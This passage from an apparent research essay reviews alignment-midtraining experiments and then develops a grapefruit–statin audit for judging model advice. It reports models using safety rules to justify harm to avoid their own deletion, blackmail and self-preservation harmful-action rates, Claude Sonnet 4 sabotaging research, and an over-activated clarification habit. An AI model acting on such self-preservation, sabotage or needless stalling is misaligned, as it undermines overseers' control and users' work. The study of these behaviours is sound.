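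Explanations had a clearer advantage against one mistake, in which a model used a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. This is over-activation, because the rule's wording seems to fit but its reason doesn't. With bare rules, Qwen2.5 made this mistake in 20% of cases and Qwen3 in 6%. Subrules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations lowered them to 2% and 0%.

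OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises its guidance around five values so that models can use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already support the answers in many of the new examples, so these examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cheese conversations had the same limitation on purpose, since either value could explain them.

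### Attempts to repeat the results

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, without some of the original data and scoring code. They asked whether the documents and the cheese conversations did more together than their separate effects would predict:

extra effect = (both − conversations only) − (documents only − neither)

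Suppose a model chooses the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with only the documents and 55% with only the conversations. If the two effects add up, the model will choose it 65% of the time with both, and the extra effect is zero. If the model chooses it 75% of the time, the extra effect is 10 points, which would suggest that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations.

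Baines and colleagues measured this for both values in each of the six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an extra effect of 16 points for American values but none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo showed 20 points for affordability and almost none for American values. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each case had only one training run, but the original result looks much less dependable than it did when based on a single pair of Llama models.

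Baines and colleagues replicated the self-preservation result more successfully. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 6% of the time after training on documents and examples, and 44% after training on examples alone. When they replaced 2% of the examples with ones that contradicted the spec, the rates rose to 31% and 65%, respectively. The documents reduced the effect of bad examples but didn't prevent it. With 20% contradictory examples, the model trained on the documents reached 67%, as high as before any of this training.

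The researchers' main experiment used an invented world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air on text about dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work, and another on text about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the two policies select the same crew. When the policies conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

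Baines and colleagues then trained the first model with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the cheapest crew was chosen, contrary to the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so asking it only about its principles would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

The reversal is less strange than it seems from the small share of examples responsible. The 2% that distinguish between the policies all favour the cheapest crew, and the other 8,028 examples give no evidence about which policy to prefer. A new employee who had read the charter, then watched colleagues ignore it each time it cost money, might also conclude that the company cares more about price. So the model may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the examples, though not the one that the documents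 support.

The same study tested whether models follow rules they have read about but never seen in an example. After learning from examples of five charter clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

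These results are weaker evidence about reasons than about rules, because the charter is mostly a procedure and some of it is arbitrary. For instance, if two crews are still tied after every other comparison, the run goes to the one with the lower registry rank, which nobody could work out from an idea of fairness. A charter whose missing clauses followed from its stated purpose would better test whether models can use that purpose.

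Results also differ on how long the effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that started with an advantage from the constitution documents kept it throughout reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from their value documents had disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, a Gemma 4 model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

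### Understanding or a stronger character

A model might also generalise well because training has strengthened a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to imitate many characters from the text they read, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on thoughtful answers about power grids teaches the model that the Assistant is conscientious. The model then avoids blackmail because a conscientious character wouldn't do it, without working out what is wrong with blackmail in that case.

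Some of Anthropic's results fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the case against sabotage is the same whatever the AI is called. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also made Claude behave better, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. But the stories also gave the characters' reasons, so this result doesn't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

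Stories about well-behaved AIs do not consistently work better than stories about badly behaved ones, which suggests that good role models are not enough. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a March 2026 test that compared the two. Researchers trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of one kind of story or the other, then on maths, code and other reasoning tasks. The stories about good behaviour led to less blackmail, but those about bad behaviour led to better results on a benchmark about concern for people's well-being. On most other conversation tests, the two kinds worked about equally well. On tests of acting as an agent, models trained on either kind did not differ significantly overall from a model trained without such stories.

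This counts against the simplest form of the character account, but not against the idea that explanations help a model learn from examples. OpenAI left out safety training, so the model had no examples of good behaviour to connect with the stories. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone had much less effect than documents followed by examples.

Understanding and character aren't exclusive, since a conscientious character may behave well by weighing reasons. To measure how much a model uses the reasons, we need cases where changing a fact changes what the same good character should do. The dilemmas don't do this, because blackmail and sabotage are wrong in all of them. A model that had become passive would also score perfectly. The Google DeepMind team ran into this problem when it had to distinguish models that refused to take a harmful action from models that had lost the ability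 to use their tools.

The team also trained Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and the trait over-activated. Each training example was reasonable, but nearly all of them called for a question, so the model learned to ask one every time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" The team suspects that a description of a trait works better if it also explains when the trait doesn't apply.

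The blackmail test could be turned into a minimal pair, two scenarios that differ in only one fact. In one run after training on the advice set, Claude explained that it would accept being wiped because the company's chief executive had approved it. In a second version, Kyle could be going ahead with the wipe without anyone's approval. Blackmail would still be wrong, but a model that had acted on the reason it gave should now alert management instead of quietly accepting the wipe.

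## When to rely on a model's advice

People who take simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, often hear that they shouldn't drink grapefruit juice. Following this rule protects them just as well whether or not they know the reason for it. A chatbot that repeats the warning from memory is as useful to them as one that knows the reason. So someone who wants good advice may not need to care whether the model understands it.

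### The case for reliability

On one view, all that matters is how often the advice is right. Travellers who only want to reach Larissa lose nothing by following a guide who merely has a correct opinion about the road. We can also measure reliability by counting mistakes, whereas the results of most tests of understanding can be explained in other ways. Models can make few mistakes on routine questions. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports average accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on four patient questions about 20 cancer drugs.

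A memorised rule can even be safer than reasoning. The antibiotic clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin because it blocks an enzyme that breaks simvastatin down. Pravastatin, a similar drug, doesn't depend on that enzyme, so a model that reasoned from the enzyme alone would approve of taking it with clarithromycin. But the Saudi regulator SFDA's *MHRA Advises Statin Users* (2008), which passes on British advice, calls for caution with that combination too, so a model that had memorised this advice would give the safer answer.

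### The case for reasons

On the other view, a good record is evidence only about the kinds of question that produced it. Users bring unusual cases, such as a patient who takes pravastatin and loves grapefruit. Rules also conflict. *Simvastatin*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, tells patients to avoid grapefruit juice and to keep taking the medicine unless a doctor tells them to stop. A patient who has just drunk a glass of juice when a tablet is due can't tell from these rules which one takes priority. Someone who knew why the juice matters would at least know to ask how much the patient drank and how large the dose is.

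Circumstances also change, but understanding doesn't always help an adviser keep up. British advice from 2008 allowed up to 10 mg of simvastatin a day with ciclosporin, a drug for transplant patients. Drug Safety Update's *Simvastatin updated advice on drug interactions*, from 2012, rules the combination out. An adviser who understood the enzyme perfectly in 2008 could not have worked out this change without the new evidence. Understanding helps more when the changed fact is in the user's question and the adviser only has to notice that it matters.

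### Moral advice

Many people think understanding matters more when the advice is moral. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses why it can seem odd, or even wrong, to trust someone else's word on a moral question. One explanation is that you should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make your own judgements. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this with Kant's idea that we should act because of our duty, and not merely in accordance with it. A person who does the right thing only because someone said so hasn't acted for the reason that makes it right.

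This argument is about the person who takes the advice, so it counts equally against deferring to an adviser who understands the matter and to one who only recites it. It may even favour a model that recites good explanations over one that understands but gives only verdicts, since people can gain understanding from a book even though the book has none. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. A model's own understanding of the reasons becomes important when the user asks how those reasons apply to a situation that no book describes.

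It also doesn't follow that people should ignore moral advice. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that testimony gives us at best knowledge, not understanding. But it argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that we may gain nothing by disregarding a reliable source.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it bases those outputs on morally relevant considerations. An article in UAB Reporter (2026), from co-author Joshua May's university, illustrates the difference. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict when it learns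 about the party, but not if the only change is that the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with new questions, to avoid contamination, and asking each question in different formats. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose an option or write a brief reply.

They argue for competence partly because it is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Someone who cares only about reliability could accept that and use the same tests. The remaining disagreement is whether competence matters for its own sake, for example when we decide whether a model deserves moral credit.

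A model can do well on ready-made dilemmas without being competent. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. On standard published dilemmas, models generally did better than people without expertise, and GPT-4o did so on four of five measures. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Their paper, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), also cites a 2022 study in which rewording a dilemma without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict. These models are old, but people asking for advice still tell long stories without marking which facts are important.

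### How often the unusual case comes up

Which view gives better practical guidance depends partly on how many real questions fall outside the familiar cases. Suppose a model that recites gets 99% of familiar questions right and 10% of unusual ones. A model that understands gets 96% of familiar questions right, because it sometimes reasons its way out of a sound rule, and 90% of unusual ones. If u is the share of unusual questions,

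reciting: 0.99 × (1 − u) + 0.10 × u = 0.99 − 0.89u
understanding: 0.96 × (1 − u) + 0.90 × u = 0.96 − 0.06u

The two are equal when 0.83u = 0.03, so u is about 3.6%.

| Unusual questions | Model that recites | Model that understands |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.1% | 95.9% |
| 3.6% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 95.4% |

If a mistake on an unusual question does ten times as much harm, the model that understands becomes the better choice once about one question in 270 is unusual.

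You can't get u from a benchmark, because its designers choose the mix of questions. Half of the questions in CORE-100 have the constraint removed, but the share of real errands without the constraint may be different. For grapefruit, a pharmacy could estimate u from its customers who take statins, the family of drugs that includes simvastatin and pravastatin, by counting how many take one that the juice doesn't affect.

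The share of unusual questions would matter much less if someone could spot them and send them to an expert. The model that recites would then answer only familiar questions and get 99% of them right. But spotting an unusual case usually requires knowing which differences matter. Simvastatin and pravastatin have similar names and treat the same condition, so a patient has no obvious way to tell that the grapefruit warning applies only to simvastatin. Many patients wouldn't know to ask. *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* reports a Saudi survey in which 62% of statin users didn't know of any interaction with grapefruit. The model could spot unusual cases itself, but a model that reliably detects when its rules stop applying already does most of what the reasons view requires.

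### What people infer from one good answer

Users also judge a model by the answers they have already seen, which works badly if its skill at one task doesn't predict its skill at another the way a person's does. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these judgements. People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision, so they focused on pairs that seemed likely to produce one.

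The people's inferences were sensible but could still be wrong about a model. Llama 2 70B correctly said what Hume thought morality is based on, which made people more confident that it would answer a simpler moral question correctly. But it failed that question, which was to pick the clearly wrong act between stabbing someone in the heart and taking games away from a son who had skipped school. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then got a nearly identical question wrong.

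A more capable model can therefore give its users more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus might trust it with all three. If the user asks it equal numbers of each type of question, it will get a third of them wrong. The weaker model will get every question right, because the user trusts it only with arithmetic.

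Vafa and colleagues also concluded, on weaker evidence, that larger models such as GPT-4 can inspire false confidence when mistakes are serious. They trained a small language model to predict how people revise their beliefs, then used its predictions to estimate how confident people would be in eight models. For a user who requires 99% confidence, each model's score is roughly the average doubt people would have about questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. So people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's, a difference that could be chance. Some difference is also expected, because people's confidence rises after a right answer, so a model that is right more often will raise it on every topic, including those where it fails.

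In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, which would be 50% if people were guessing. The result was about 59% or 60% for people reading ordinary explanations, and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. Those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

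In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version had no explanation, only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations, 57% with none). On multiple-choice questions, people also had to give their own answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%.

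The researchers chose many questions the models found hard, so the models were right only about half to two-thirds of the time. This makes people look more overconfident than they would be with a current model on everyday questions. Most participants weren't experts, which is also true of most people who need advice. Participants responded sensibly when a model said "I am not sure". In a simulation that matched such phrases to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates followed its accuracy more closely, although their own answers didn't improve.

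People may judge moral advice just as poorly. May told UAB Reporter that recent studies found many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. People also prefer longer explanations even when the extra length doesn't help them judge accuracy, so this preference is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

### Auditing the grapefruit rule

A person who can't judge a model from one answer can ask several related questions, and an evaluator can do this systematically for a single rule. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix* gives the reason for one such rule, the warning against taking some drugs with grapefruit juice. An enzyme called CYP3A4 in the small intestine breaks down many drugs before they reach the blood. Grapefruit juice can block it, so more of the drug gets through. *Hazardous Interactions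 Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* describes a trial with ten volunteers in which drinking 200 mL of the juice a day for three days raised exposure to simvastatin 3.6-fold. Too much simvastatin can damage muscle, which can cause kidney failure.

The evaluator first needs to know the right answers, but published advice sometimes conflicts. LeWine's *Do I need to avoid grapefruit if I am on a statin?* says grapefruit doesn't affect pravastatin, and the NHS's *Pravastatin* tells patients to eat as normal. But *Taking statins with other medicines*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), tells all statin users to avoid grapefruit juice because it affects some statins. A model that warns a pravastatin patient about grapefruit may be repeating this blanket advice.

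The advice on small amounts is also disputed. Pharmacist's Letter's *CYP'n on Grapefruit Juice With Statins* notes a continuing debate about whether patients on the affected statins need to avoid grapefruit at all. *What's the Deal with Grapefruit Juice?* (2016) summarises an argument that the extra simvastatin might prevent enough heart disease to make up for the added risk to muscle. The questions should therefore specify a large glass every day, for which the official advice is clear. For pravastatin, "yes, but check with your pharmacist" should count as a correct answer.

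With the answers settled, the evaluator can ask about simvastatin and then make the following changes, using a new conversation each time:

| Change | Right advice | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Avoid the juice | The model doesn't know the rule |
| Pravastatin instead of simvastatin | No need to avoid it | It applies the rule to all statins |
| The patient has just changed jobs | Avoid the juice | Its answer depends on irrelevant details |
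| Pomelo instead of grapefruit | Avoid the fruit | It has tied the rule to the word "grapefruit" |

The FDA says that pomelos might have the same effect as grapefruit, so a question about pomelos tests whether a model understands the grapefruit rule, just as a question about milk tests the rule about burning oil. If a model gets only the pomelo question wrong, people can still rely on its advice about grapefruit. If it changes its advice because of the patient's job, people shouldn't rely on any single answer from it, even a correct one.

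Next, the evaluator asks the model what would reverse its advice. One good answer is a switch to a statin that CYP3A4 doesn't break down. Another is that the patient gave up grapefruit a week ago, since *Medicinal importance of grapefruit juice and its interaction with various drugs* reports that the effect disappears within three to seven days of the last drink. The evaluator then gives the model the changed case and checks that its advice reverses, as in the study that asked models to edit medical cases. A model that passes could help a patient prepare questions for a doctor about switching drugs, but the doctor would still have to decide, because the choice of statin depends on much more than grapefruit.

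The evaluator should also compare the model's stated reason with its answers. The NHS page on simvastatin says that grapefruit juice "can stop the medicine working properly", which a reader could easily take to mean that the juice weakens the drug. If that were true, a larger dose would make up for the juice, but on the FDA's account it would add to an overdose. So if a model's explanation is that the juice weakens simvastatin, the evaluator should ask it whether to take an extra tablet. If it correctly answers no, its advice is good but its explanation is bad, and people should rely on the advice without drawing their own conclusions from the explanation.

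The allergy drug fexofenadine is a useful comparison because grapefruit juice does weaken it, by blocking proteins that help the body absorb it. The advice is still to avoid the juice, but a model that gives the enzyme as the reason is probably reciting. Both comparisons can show whether a stated reason is true and fits the model's other answers, but not whether it is faithful.

Swapping the two statins is the central test, but a model could pass it from memory. Harvard Health Publishing's *Grapefruit and medication* lists simvastatin among the affected drugs and pravastatin among those with little or no interaction. It also separates two blood-pressure drugs, felodipine and amlodipine, so testing with that pair has the same weakness. The evaluator can avoid this problem by inventing a drug that CYP3A4 breaks down and asking about a swallowed version and an injected one. Grapefruit juice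 acts mainly on the enzyme in the intestine, which an injection bypasses, so only the swallowed version needs a strong warning. Both questions include the enzyme's name, so the name can't reveal the answer.

Suppose that three models answer each of these questions 20 times, with the following invented results, scored for selectivity like the car wash pairs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
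| Warns about simvastatin | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Warns about pravastatin | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Selectivity on real drugs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Warns about invented drug, swallowed | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Warns about invented drug, injected | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Selectivity on invented drug | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Model A is safe for someone who only wants to know whether to give up grapefruit, since its worst error is to make a pravastatin patient avoid it unnecessarily. It would be a bad source for anyone choosing between statins. Model B seems to reproduce the list of drugs without the reason they are on it. For those drugs it is as good as Model C, as the reliability view predicts, and the difference matters only when someone asks about an unlisted drug. Model C's answers depend on why drugs interact with grapefruit, so it is the only one of the three worth consulting about a new drug before a pharmacist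 confirms the answer.

Twenty runs are too few to justify much confidence in any of the models. A model that failed to warn about simvastatin 14% of the time would still answer all 20 correctly in about one audit out of 20. Showing with the same confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row, preferably to questions in many different wordings.

Even then, the result would apply only to grapefruit. Model C might wrongly conclude from the enzyme that pravastatin is safe with clarithromycin, while Model B might have memorised the warning against combining them.
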